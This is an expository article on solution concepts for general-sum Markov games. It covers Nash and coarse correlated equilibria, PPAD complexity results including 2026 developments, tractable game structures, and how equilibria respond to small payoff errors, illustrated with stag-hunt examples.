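# Robust alternatives to Nash equilibrium in general-sum Markov games, and how to compute them

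## Markov games and their equilibria

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is a mathematical model of several agents acting over time in a shared environment. At each step every agent picks an action, and the actions together determine what each agent earns and what situation they all face next. Researchers use the model to study multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several software agents learn by trial and error at the same time. In most applications, such as driving or trading, the agents' interests conflict only in part. Two drivers at a junction, for example, both want to avoid a crash, but each wants to go first. A game is called general-sum when its payoffs are not assumed to be either opposed or shared.

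In the video game Overcooked, cooks share a cramped kitchen and must prepare and deliver meals together. Two agents learning to play it settle into habits after enough practice. For example, one might fetch ingredients while the other handles plates, and they might pass each other clockwise. The rules don't favour clockwise, so another pair may settle on the opposite. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports distinct conventions of this sort among Overcooked agents trained by self-play, meaning with copies of themselves.

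A pair of policies is an equilibrium if neither agent would do better by changing its own policy alone. When several agents learn at once, "the best policy" has no clear meaning, because what is best for one agent depends on the others, and the others keep changing. An equilibrium provides a point at which learning can stop and a condition that an outside observer can check. It is also a forecast of what self-interested agents will do, though a weak one if the game has many equilibria.

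### States, actions and policies

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines a finite-horizon Markov game by a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a number of steps H (the horizon), transition probabilities and rewards. The joint action **a** lists what all players do at once. P(s′ | s, **a**) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and rᵢ(s, **a**) is player i's immediate reward. Both depend on every player's action, so a cook who carries a plate to the stove earns nothing if the partner has not put food on it. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's reward is always the negative of the other's.

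Some games have no natural last step. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, study the discounted infinite-horizon version, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor and 0 ≤ γ < 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight. 1 − γ can also be read as the chance that the game ends after any given step.

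A policy assigns probabilities to a player's actions. These probabilities depend on the current state and the step number under a Markov policy, and on the state alone under a stationary policy. The step number matters when there is a deadline, since a cook with two steps left should not start a soup. Without a deadline, the future from a given state looks the same whenever the players reach it. Zhang and Mazumdar call policies that depend only on the state "Markov" rather than "stationary".

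### From a state to a one-shot game

Given everyone's policies, the value Vᵢ(s) is the total reward player i can expect from state s onward. The Q-function Qᵢ(s, **a**) is the same total if the players take the joint action **a** now and return to their policies afterwards:

Qᵢ(s, **a**) = rᵢ(s, **a**) + Σ P(s′ | s, **a**) Vᵢ(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. In a finite-horizon game, Vᵢ(s′) is the value at the next step. In the discounted version, a factor γ multiplies the sum.

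At a fixed state, the Q-values give each player a payoff for every joint action. These payoffs define a one-shot game, called the stage game at that state. They already include future rewards, so a player can reason about the stage game as if nothing came after it.

Most of the examples that follow use the stag hunt, a story that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, as the stage game. Two hunters separately choose whether to hunt stag or hare. It takes both to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone.

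| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Hunt hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

The first number in each cell is the payoff to the hunter choosing the row. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independently chosen strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 2. Both hunting hare is another, because a hunter who switches to stag drops from 2 to 0. In a third, each hunter chooses stag with probability 1/2. Stag then yields 4 × 1/2 = 2 on average, the same as hare, so neither hunter gains by switching. Stag is the better choice when the partner hunts stag with probability above 1/2, and hare is better when that probability is below 1/2.

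### Backward induction

A finite-horizon game can be solved backward from its last step. Suppose the two hunters start at a camp. At step 1, each either rests for an immediate reward of 3 or walks toward the forest for an immediate reward of 0. If both walk, they play the stag hunt at step 2. If either rests, both receive 0 at step 2.

Start with the forest. If the hunters would both hunt stag there, reaching it is worth 4 to each. Adding that to the step-1 rewards gives the stage game at the camp: 4 each if both walk, 3 each if both rest, and 0 for the walker against 3 for the rester if they split. Both walking is a Nash equilibrium of this game, since a hunter who rests instead gets 3 rather than 4. (Both resting is one too.)

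But if both hunters would hunt hare in the forest, reaching it is worth only 2. Resting now gives a hunter 3 whatever the partner does, while walking gives at most 2, so the only equilibrium at the camp is for both to rest. The equilibrium they would have played in the forest therefore keeps them from ever going there.

The same procedure works for games with more steps. It sets all values after the last step to zero, builds the stage game at every state of the last step, solves each one, records the values, and moves back a step. The resulting policies form a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. Solving the stage games is the hard part, since a general-sum stage game can have several solutions, and the choice among them affects every earlier stage. An infinite-horizon game also has no last step to start from, so the values at all states must be consistent with each other simultaneously.

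### Nash equilibrium and exploitability

In a Markov game, a set of independent policies is a Nash equilibrium if, from every starting state, no player can raise its value by switching to another policy while the others keep theirs. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) points out that the Nash equilibria of a general-sum game can have different values, unlike those of a two-player zero-sum game. Finding even one is PPAD-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

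Learned policies are rarely exact equilibria, so we need to measure how far off they are. A player's possible gain from a starting state is the best value it could get against the others' current policies minus the value it gets now. The largest such gain across all players and starting states is the exploitability of the policies, which Chen and colleagues call the gap. If it is at most δ, the policies form a δ-approximate Nash equilibrium. (Most papers write ε for this tolerance, but we use ε for something else below.) Measuring exploitability is much easier than finding an equilibrium because the other players' policies are held fixed and become part of the environment, so each player faces a single-agent problem.

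For example, if both hunters go for stag with probability 0.6, each earns 2.24 on average. A hunter who alone switched to stag every time would earn 2.4, so the exploitability is 0.16.

Policies with low exploitability do not necessarily resemble a Nash equilibrium. If a lone stag hunter earned 2.1 instead of 0, hunting stag would be better whatever the partner did, and the only Nash equilibrium would be for both to hunt stag and earn 4 each. If both hunted hare, exploitability would still be only 0.1, but each would earn half as much.

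### Correlated equilibrium and no-regret learning

Nash equilibrium requires the players to randomise independently. Suppose the hunters instead watch the same coin, and both hunt stag on heads and hare on tails. Each earns 3 on average, and neither gains by deviating, because each does best by hunting what the other hunts. A correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over actions in which no player gains by departing from its recommended action after seeing it. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) requires only that no player gains by committing to a fixed strategy before seeing its recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a CCE.

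CCEs are attractive because simple learning rules find them. When the same game is repeated for T rounds, a player's regret is what the best single action would have earned against the others' actual play, minus what the player earned. A no-regret algorithm drives average regret to zero or below as T grows, however the others behave. Multiplicative weights, a standard example, plays each action with a probability that grows exponentially in the payoff the action would have earned so far.

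To see why this leads to a CCE, suppose we log every round's joint action and draw one entry at random, which gives a joint distribution over actions. If some hunter could gain 0.1 on average by ignoring the draw and always playing hare, then always playing hare would have earned that hunter 0.1 more per round than it actually earned, so its average regret would be at least 0.1. If every player has low average regret, then no player can gain much by switching to a fixed action. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) states that the average joint play is an approximate CCE whose error is at most the largest regret divided by T. A correlated equilibrium requires a stronger guarantee, low swap regret, as *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) explains. Swap regret compares what a player earned with what it would have earned by replacing each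 action, wherever it occurred, with some other action.

The log of the players' joint actions approaches a CCE, but their individual action frequencies, played independently, may not. For example, two hunters who alternate in step between both hunting stag and both hunting hare average 3 each. Each hunts stag half the time, but if they each did so independently, they would average only 2.

The method carries over to Markov games if the players run no-regret updates at each state and pass the resulting values backward, as in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025). Chen and colleagues describe an algorithm, built partly on no-regret learning, that finds an approximate CCE with a number of samples proportional to the sum of the players' action counts. Estimating the whole game first takes a number proportional to their product. For ten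 players with five actions each, the sum is 50 and the product is nearly ten million.

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, list several drawbacks of settling for a CCE. Players need some way to coordinate, like the hunters' coin. The set of CCEs can be large, which makes it hard to choose among them. A CCE can also include strictly dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative whatever the others do, and no player would have a reason of its own to use those. The stag hunt has too few actions for a CCE to include dominated strategies, but it does have a large set of CCEs. Any distribution over its four outcomes is a CCE as long as neither mismatch is more likely than either match, and a hunter's average payoff can be anything from 2 to 4.

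### Entropy, KL divergence and the notation

The alternatives to Nash equilibrium in the following sections change what each player optimises. Some make the player's own choices partly random, which requires a measure of randomness. Others have the player prepare for an opponent whose play is slightly worse for them than the real opponent's, which requires a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

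Entropy measures randomness. For probabilities p it equals −Σ p log p, with natural logarithms. A hunter who always picks stag has entropy 0, and one who picks stag with probability 1/2 has entropy 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q), measures how far a distribution p lies from a reference q. It is zero when the two are equal. If a partner hunts stag with probability 0.9 and a cautious hunter imagines 0.5, the divergence of the imagined distribution from the real one is 0.51. Swapping p and q gives 0.37, so the order matters.

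The notation follows Mazumdar and colleagues. Each player minimises its expected loss (the negative of its payoff) plus ε·ν(π), where π is its own strategy and ν, the regulariser, is a strictly convex function such as negative entropy. Raising the weight ε, called the temperature, makes optimisation less exact and play more random. At ε = 0, players optimise exactly, as in Nash equilibrium. Equilibria of players with a positive ε are quantal response equilibria.

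A risk-averse player evaluates its strategy against an imagined opponent who tries to hurt it but incurs a penalty of D/τ, where D, often the KL divergence, measures how far the imagined strategy departs from the real opponent's. For the imagined partner in the example above, the penalty is 5.1 at τ = 0.1, more than anything at stake in the stag hunt, but only about 0.05 at τ = 10. **A higher τ therefore means more risk aversion**, because the player considers harmful departures that carry a smaller penalty. As τ falls to zero, the imagined strategy approaches the real opponent's strategy.

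Some papers use the inverse of ε. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the regulariser the weight 1/ε, so its ε measures precision, and Nash equilibrium is the limit as ε goes to infinity. A temperature of 0.1 here is a precision of 10 in that paper. Its τ runs in the same direction as the τ above.

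## Deciding whether a Nash equilibrium can be computed

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, but his proof rests on a fixed-point theorem and gives no fast way to find one. Computer scientists often measure a problem's difficulty by how long it takes to tell whether a solution exists. Since a Nash equilibrium always exists in these games, they needed another way to measure the difficulty of finding one.

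### The end-of-line problem

Christos Papadimitriou introduced a class of problems called PPAD in 1994. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) explains that every problem in the class reduces to a single problem, End-of-the-Line.

The problem involves a huge set of points, each labelled with a string of n zeros and ones. Arrows join some of the points, and no point has more than one arrow coming in or more than one going out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. The point 00…0 has an arrow out but none in, so it starts a line. The task is to find any other point where a line starts or ends. There must be one, because the set is finite and the line from 00…0 must end.

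The difficulty is that the solver isn't given the whole line. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) uses a version in which the solver gets two small circuits, one that computes the next point on the line and one that computes the previous point. With n = 3, the line might run 000 → 101 → 011 → 110, which takes three steps to follow to the end. With n = 100, the line can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ points, and a computer following it at a billion points a second could need 40 trillion years. Studying the circuits might reveal a shortcut, but no known shortcut always works.

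A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm can translate End-of-the-Line into it, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, since the problems in PPAD could turn out to be easy even if P and NP differ. Some questions about Nash equilibria are NP-hard, such as whether a game has an equilibrium in which the players' total payoff reaches a given level, so finding an equilibrium with a high total payoff is harder than finding an arbitrary one.

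### What is proved for one-shot games

The hardness proofs build a game out of a circuit. Each wire of the circuit becomes a player, and the player's probability of choosing one of its actions represents the value on the wire. The payoffs reward each player for setting its value correctly, given the values on the wires that feed it. Because the wires may run in loops, a solver can't always compute the values one after another. The proofs also have to hold when the values are slightly wrong. For the standard type of circuit, *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) shows that finding values that satisfy every gate to within a constant error is PPAD-complete if the error is below 1/6 and takes polynomial time if it is 1/6 or more.

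For games, too, the answer depends on the tolerance δ, the most that any player may gain by deviating. Below, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and N is the number of actions per player.

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete with three or more players, and Chen, Deng and Teng extended the result to two. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites both results for the case where the tolerance δ shrinks like one over a power of the game's size N. The theorems need no unproven assumption, but they rule out an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in both N and 1/δ only if some PPAD problem has no polynomial-time algorithm.

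Many users would accept a fixed tolerance δ, say 0.05, however large the game. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that this makes the problem easier. Suppose we draw about log N / δ² actions at random from each player's strategy in an exact equilibrium of a two-player game. If each player then mixes evenly over the actions drawn, every action's expected payoff stays close to what it was. So some pair of short lists of actions forms an approximate equilibrium, and an algorithm can find one by trying every such pair. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, gives the running time as N to the power O(log N / δ²).

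This is quasi-polynomial time, because the exponent grows only as fast as log N. The algorithm is still of little practical use. For 10,000 actions and δ = 0.1, even with the hidden constant set to 1, each list has about 920 entries, and there are more than 10^1000 possible lists.

Rubinstein proved in 2016 that no algorithm for two-player games can be much faster. For some small fixed δ, the running time must grow roughly as N to the power log N. This theorem needs an extra assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) states it as the assumption that solving End-of-the-Line takes time exponential in the size of the circuits, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Golowich extended the matching lower bound to tolerances that shrink as the game grows, and showed that the 1/δ² in the exponent can't be substantially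 improved.

Polynomial-time algorithms exist for loose tolerances, and Deng and colleagues list the best guarantees as about 0.31 for two players and 0.5 for three. In the stag hunt, where payoffs run from 0 to 4, a tolerance of 0.31 corresponds to 1.24. Suppose one hunter always hunts stag while the other flips a coin between stag and hare. The second earns 3 and could earn 4, but this pair of strategies is within the tolerance. Nobody knows whether polynomial time suffices for two players at tolerances between Rubinstein's unspecified constant and 0.31. Deng and colleagues also show that for any fixed δ below 1, the tolerance at which any strategies would qualify, there is some number of players at which finding a δ-approximate equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time, again under the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD.

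These theorems describe how the difficulty of computing an equilibrium grows with the size of the game, and small games remain easy. In a two-player game with five actions each, each player has 31 possible sets of actions to mix over, which gives 961 pairs. For each pair, a solver can quickly check whether there is an equilibrium in which the players mix over those sets. With 20 actions each, there are about a trillion pairs to check.

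### Changes in 2026

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. The original Exponential Time Hypothesis held that solving it takes time exponential in n. In October 2026 an internal Claude model refuted the hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents the algorithm and a computer-checked proof. An OpenAI model independently found a similar result.

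The version for PPAD has not been refuted. A solver can rewrite End-of-the-Line as a 3-SAT problem of about the same size, so a large enough speed-up for 3-SAT would have refuted both. But Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithms reduce the exponent only by a power of a logarithm, and the hypothesis for PPAD already allows for savings that small. The algorithms don't help compute equilibria in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

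An internal OpenAI model proved another assumption, the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, in a paper that the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) attributes the conjecture to Babichenko and colleagues. The conjecture is that finding suitable values for a circuit's gates stays PPAD-hard even if a small fixed share of the gates can be wrong and the rest need only be right to within a small fixed error. If more than a fifth of the gates can be wrong, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give a polynomial-time algorithm. Golowich's lower bound relied on both the conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, so it now depends only on that hypothesis.

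Worst-case hardness theorems don't rule out that most games are easy to solve. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) credits Fleming and colleagues with a proof of average-case hardness for PPAD. Such a proof must rely on a further assumption or a restricted model of computation, because an unconditional one would settle whether P equals NP, which was still open at the end of November 2026, according to GeekRadar's *AI agents are tackling P versus NP* (2026). The proof also concerns instances drawn from a particular distribution, which may not resemble the games that arise in traffic or trading.

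None of this makes Nash equilibrium easier to compute, so a polynomial-time method for all general-sum games would also solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. A method claimed to do this much more likely needs some special structure, accepts a loose tolerance, or computes something other than a Nash equilibrium.

### Why coarse correlated equilibria become hard

A one-shot game is a Markov game with one state and one step, so Nash equilibria are at least as hard to compute in Markov games as in one-shot games. The same is true of robust Nash equilibria, which also guard against a wrong model of the game. CCEs seem more practical because they are easy to compute in a one-shot game. In the stag hunt, the unknowns are the probabilities of the four outcomes. The condition that the first hunter doesn't gain by always hunting hare is a linear inequality in those probabilities, and every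 other condition is also linear. Linear programming can therefore find a CCE in polynomial time.

In a Markov game, the payoffs of a stage game include future values, which depend on how the players act later. If the policy can depend on the step number, backward induction solves the later steps first, so the future values are fixed numbers and each stage is again a linear program. A stationary policy must use the same probabilities now and later, so the unknown probabilities also appear in the payoffs and the conditions are no longer linear.

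*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proved that finding a stationary CCE in a discounted game is PPAD-hard, even with only two players, a fixed discount factor and a fixed tolerance. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford also proved hardness for stationary CCEs. Daskalakis and colleagues needed no assumption for the strict version, in which no player can gain by deviating, whatever the starting state. For the version that averages over starting states, they assumed the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. OpenAI's proof removes that assumption.

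The proof uses turn-based games, in which only one player's action matters at each state. Correlating the players' actions at such a state has no effect, because the other player's action changes nothing. A CCE in these games therefore amounts to a Nash equilibrium, so the hardness of computing Nash equilibria applies to CCEs too. This left open whether CCEs are also hard to compute in games where they do not reduce to Nash equilibria.

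*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that these equilibria are hard to compute. It uses games in which one player, the controller, alone decides the next state, while both players affect the rewards. Each wire of a circuit becomes a state, and the wire's value is the action (0 or 1) that the other player usually takes there. That player earns 1 for matching the controller's action, and the controller earns 1 whenever the other player plays 1.

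A NOT gate makes wire v carry the opposite of wire u. At state v, the controller's action 0 leads to state u, and action 1 leads to a dead end worth 1/2, on a scale where earning 1 forever is worth 1. If the other player usually plays 0 at u, then u is worth less than 1/2 to the controller, so the controller plays 1 at v, and the other player does best to play 1 too. If the other player usually plays 1 at u, then u is worth more than 1/2, and both play 0 at v.

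Now suppose that action 0 at v leads back to v itself, so that v must carry the opposite of its own value. A policy that depends on the step number can alternate between 0 and 1, and backward induction finds the pattern. A stationary policy can't alternate, so it must be at the one balance point, where the other player plays 1 exactly half the time and v is worth exactly 1/2. Finding the balance point is easy for one state, but in a large network of gates with interlocking loops, finding balance points for all states at once is as hard as End-of-the-Line.

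Farina and colleagues also identify a slightly weaker kind of CCE that no-regret learning finds efficiently in games with one controller. The players share a random seed at the start, and the seed picks a stationary policy for each of them for the whole game. Two hunters using it would flip their coin once and then hunt the same animal on every visit to the forest. A stationary CCE, which is PPAD-hard to compute, requires them to flip again on each visit.

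### Structures that make Nash equilibrium computable

Some games have a structure that avoids the hardness results, and it is worth checking for one before giving up on Nash.

The best-known case in which a Nash equilibrium can be computed is the **two-player zero-sum game**. A game qualifies if the two players' rewards add up to zero, or to the same constant, at every state and joint action. The players' future values then also have a constant sum, so every stage game is constant-sum and can be solved by linear programming. With an infinite horizon and a common discount factor, the values converge to the solution as the backward step is repeated, as Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953.

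No-regret learning also works in two-player zero-sum games. Let x and y be the two players' action frequencies in a CCE, and let v be the first player's average payoff. The first player can't gain by switching to a fixed action, so no action earns more than v against y. The second player can't gain that way either, so no action against x reduces the first player's payoff below v. Therefore x and y, played independently, form a Nash equilibrium with value v. This argument fails in general-sum games because one player's payoff doesn't determine the other's.

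A game is a **potential game** if some function Φ of the joint action changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches action. When players take turns improving their own payoffs, each switch raises Φ, so they must eventually stop, and they stop at a Nash equilibrium. To test a two-player game, we take two actions for each player and go round the four resulting outcomes, changing one player's action at a time. It is a potential game exactly when the switching players' payoff changes add up to zero for every such choice of actions. In the stag hunt, starting from both players hunting stag, these changes are −2, +2, −2 and +2. They add up to zero, so the stag hunt is a potential game, with Φ = 2 when the players choose the same action and Φ = 0 otherwise.

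A Markov game can be a potential game at every state without being a Markov potential game. For example, nobody might earn anything at the first state, while each joint action leads to its own final state, where the players have no choices and collect a fixed payoff. Every state is then trivially a potential game, but the whole could be any one-shot game. A Markov potential game needs a single function that changes by the same amount as a player's total value whenever that player alone changes its policy. Two kinds of game easily meet this condition. In one, all players receive the same reward everywhere, so they can be treated as a single agent that picks joint actions. In the other, every state is a potential game and the players' actions don't affect which state comes next.

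A **zero-sum polymatrix game** extends the two-player case to many players. For example, several patrols might each play a separate game against each of several smugglers, with each player's payoff being the sum over its games. A game has this form if all players' payoffs add up to zero for every joint action and the effect of one opponent's switch on a player's payoff doesn't depend on what a third player does. In a Markov game, the pairwise structure is lost if several players jointly determine the next state, because future values then depend on their combined actions. Farina and colleagues cite a method that efficiently finds time-dependent Nash equilibria when one player controls the transitions. As in the two-player case, the players' separate action frequencies in a CCE form a Nash equilibrium.

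A Nash equilibrium is also easy to compute in turn-based games with a finite horizon. Only one player acts at each stage, so backward induction can work from the last stage to the first, choosing the action with the highest value for that player. The problem becomes PPAD-hard when the horizon is infinite and the policies must be stationary. Monotone games, whose combined gradients satisfy a convexity-like condition, are also tractable.

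### The case for a time-dependent CCE

Most general-sum games have none of these structures. However, Daskalakis and colleagues note that the hardness theorem for CCEs applies only to stationary policies.

| Type of CCE | What the recommendations depend on | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Current state | PPAD-hard |
| Time-dependent | Current state and step number | Polynomial |
| History-dependent | Earlier events in the game as well | Polynomial |

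A time-dependent CCE is available for every general-sum Markov game, whatever the payoffs or transitions. If the game has a deadline, good policies depend on the step number anyway, so time dependence is not a drawback.

Agents can also learn such equilibria without knowing the rules or estimating the payoff of every joint action. In V-learning, each player keeps only an estimate of its own value at each state and step, and a no-regret learner that chooses among its own actions. The learner treats the other players as part of a changing environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the number of samples then grows with the size of the largest single action set rather than the product of the sizes of all the players' action sets.

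V-learning's policies depend on the history of play. Daskalakis and colleagues designed another algorithm, SPoCMAR, whose policies depend only on the state and the step number. The number of samples it needs grows linearly with the number of players and polynomially with everything else. The players can run it without a central coordinator if they share a source of random numbers.

This argument is strong for a company that runs a fleet of warehouse robots, because the company can give every robot the same random seed and no robot has an owner who would want it to deviate. The company could settle for a CCE, provided it is content with whichever one the learning algorithm finds.

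### What a CCE costs

The case weakens when the agents belong to different people. To follow a CCE, they need a common signal while they play, and cars from rival manufacturers may not have one. Without it, their play may no longer be an equilibrium. In an example from Farina and colleagues, both players play 0 with probability 4/5 and both play 1 otherwise, so the player who is paid for matching always matches. If they choose independently with the same frequencies, they match only 68% of the time, and that player could match 80% of the time by always playing 0.

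A CCE can include the dominated strategies that Mazumdar and colleagues object to. Suppose each hunter has a third option, hunting stag with a blunt spear, which always gives a payoff 0.1 lower than using the usual spear and doesn't affect the partner's payoff. A coin tells both to hunt hare on heads and to hunt stag with blunt spears on tails, so each gets 2.95 on average. A hunter who committed in advance to the usual spear would get only 2, because the partner hunts hare half the time, and one who committed to hare would also get 2. The arrangement is therefore a CCE, even though half the time it tells both hunters to use a spear that is worse in every situation. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a hunter told to use the blunt spear would do better by switching to the usual one.

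Choosing among many CCEs also gets harder in a longer game, because the players face the choice at every state and step. Two groups of agents that learn separately may settle on different equilibria.

Time-dependent policies also take more space to store. For a discounted game without a deadline, Daskalakis and colleagues cut play off after log(1/δ)/(1 − γ) steps, when little reward remains. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, that is about 460 steps, so the policy needs about 460 rules for each state, where a stationary policy needs one. V-learning's output is even harder to use. The players jointly draw a past episode from the training record and act as they did then. At the next step, they draw again from earlier episodes that passed through the state they have reached. They have to keep the record and coordinate their draws throughout play.

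Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, add that policies used in practice are typically stationary. Stationary Nash equilibria and stationary CCE are both PPAD-hard to compute, so a designer who needs stationary policies does not make the worst case easier by switching from Nash equilibrium to CCE. The switch also means that the agents can no longer run independently.

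## How a small payoff error changes a Nash equilibrium

Even when a game is small enough to solve, solving it requires the payoffs, and a learning algorithm has only estimates of them. Nash equilibrium is often called brittle under such errors, but "brittle" can refer to three separate problems. First, an algorithm may switch to a very different equilibrium when the payoffs change slightly. Second, strategies that are almost an equilibrium may be far from every exact equilibrium. Third, a policy may do badly when its partner departs from the equilibrium, which tests with noisy and unfamiliar partners can measure.

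Robustness to payoff errors may not protect a player when others deviate from the equilibrium. In the stag hunt, both players hunting stag remains an equilibrium even if every payoff is off by almost 1, but a player who hunts stag alone still gets nothing.

### A switch between two equilibria

Gonzales and colleagues illustrate the switching with a game in which two players each choose action 1 or action 2. Each earns 1 if both choose action 1, α if both choose action 2, and 0 if they differ. For any positive α, the game has three Nash equilibria: both choose action 1, both choose action 2, or each chooses action 1 with probability α/(1 + α).

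A solver has to return one of the equilibria. Payoff dominance selects the one that gives every player a higher payoff. In a symmetric game like this one, risk dominance selects the equilibrium where a player would lose more if they alone deviated. Here both rules select action 1 when α is below 1 and action 2 when α is above 1.

Suppose the true α is 1, but the estimate could be either 1 − η or 1 + η. The payoffs differ by 2η between these two estimates. Each player's strategy changes by 2 in total, because the probability of action 1 falls from 1 to 0 and that of action 2 rises from 0 to 1. The ratio of strategy change to payoff change is therefore 1/η, which is 100 for an error of 0.01 and 1,000 for an error of 0.001. Because no fixed number bounds this ratio as η shrinks, the equilibrium strategies are not a Lipschitz continuous function of the payoffs.

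Having several equilibria makes the jump in Gonzales and colleagues' example possible, but the selection rule causes it. Both pure equilibria exist at α = 0.99 and at α = 1.01, so a solver that always returned action 1 would never jump. One that always returned the mixed equilibrium would move only from 0.4975 to 0.5025. The example therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the instability comes from having several equilibria and not from a particular selection rule.

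Still, no rule can avoid jumps in every game, as a single-agent example shows. Suppose action 1 pays 0 and action 2 pays t. Only action 1 is optimal when t is negative, and only action 2 when t is positive, so the strategy must jump at t = 0 under any rule, again with a ratio of 1/η. Gonzales and colleagues are therefore right that Nash equilibria lack Lipschitz stability, but the general reason is that payoffs can tie.

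### Equilibria that disappear

A solver can keep to one equilibrium only as long as that equilibrium exists. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, gives a game with tied payoffs in which one vanishes. It amounts to a stag hunt in a forest without hares (with the stag's value rescaled to 4):

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

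The hunters are in a Nash equilibrium when both hunt hare, because each gets 0 and would still get 0 by switching to stag alone. If two hare hunters instead get in each other's way and lose 0.01 each, hunting stag is better whatever the partner does, so the only equilibrium is for both to hunt stag. A loss of a millionth would have the same effect. A solver that returned "hare" before the change must now return "stag", and each hunter's payoff rises from 0 to 4.

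If the two hare hunters gain 0.01 instead, the equilibrium survives and another appears beside it, in which each hunts stag with probability 0.0025.

As the payoff error shrinks to zero, equilibria of the estimated game can converge only to equilibria of the true game. But the true game may have an equilibrium, such as the hare equilibrium, with no equilibrium of the estimated game near it. An equilibrium of the true game is **essential** if, for every positive distance, there is a payoff error below which every estimated game has an equilibrium within that distance of it.

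Wu and Jiang proved in 1962 that in almost all finite games every equilibrium is essential, as *Essential equilibrium in normal-form games with perturbed actions and payoffs* (2018) recounts. *Essential equilibria in normal-form games* (Carbonell-Nicolau, 2010) extends the result to many games with infinitely many actions. A slight change in the payoffs can suddenly remove equilibria, but it can't create new ones far from all the existing ones. The paper's proof uses a theorem by Fort, which implies that a set with this property changes continuously at almost all games, in a topological sense of "almost all".

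The theorem is only partly reassuring, because games that people design often have ties. In a kitchen game that rewards only delivered soup, every action earns the same when two steps are left and no soup is ready. The theorem also doesn't give the size of a safe error. If two hare hunters gained 0.01 each, their equilibrium would be essential, but errors just above 0.005 could remove it. Nor does the theorem cover how an equilibrium is selected. At α = 1, all three equilibria in the game of Gonzales and colleagues are essential, but the equilibrium that each of the two selection rules picks still changes abruptly there.

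Some games have no essential equilibrium. For example, when every payoff is zero, every combination of strategies is an equilibrium, but adding a tiny bonus to the right action can eliminate any one of them. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) notes that a refinement of Nash equilibrium must allow sets of equilibria as solutions to guarantee that every game has a solution.

Pahl and Pimienta (2024) characterise the sets of equilibria that survive small payoff changes, even after someone rewrites the game in an equivalent form. In generic two-player games with successive moves, these are the sets with a nonzero index. The index is a signed count of the equilibria that remain nearby after a typical small change. The hare equilibrium has index 0, since one change leaves no equilibrium nearby and another leaves two, which count as +1 and −1. A set that survives is of limited use to a learning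 algorithm, which still has to choose one strategy from it.

### Approximate equilibria far from exact ones

Solvers usually stop once no player can gain more than some tolerance δ. In a game from Dán's lecture, there is an outcome where two players each earn 1 and the first could gain δ/2 by switching actions. If the first player switched, the second would want to switch too, and both would then earn 500. That outcome is the only Nash equilibrium, but a solver with tolerance δ may stop where both players earn 1. A smaller tolerance would prevent this here, but for every tolerance there is another game with the same problem.

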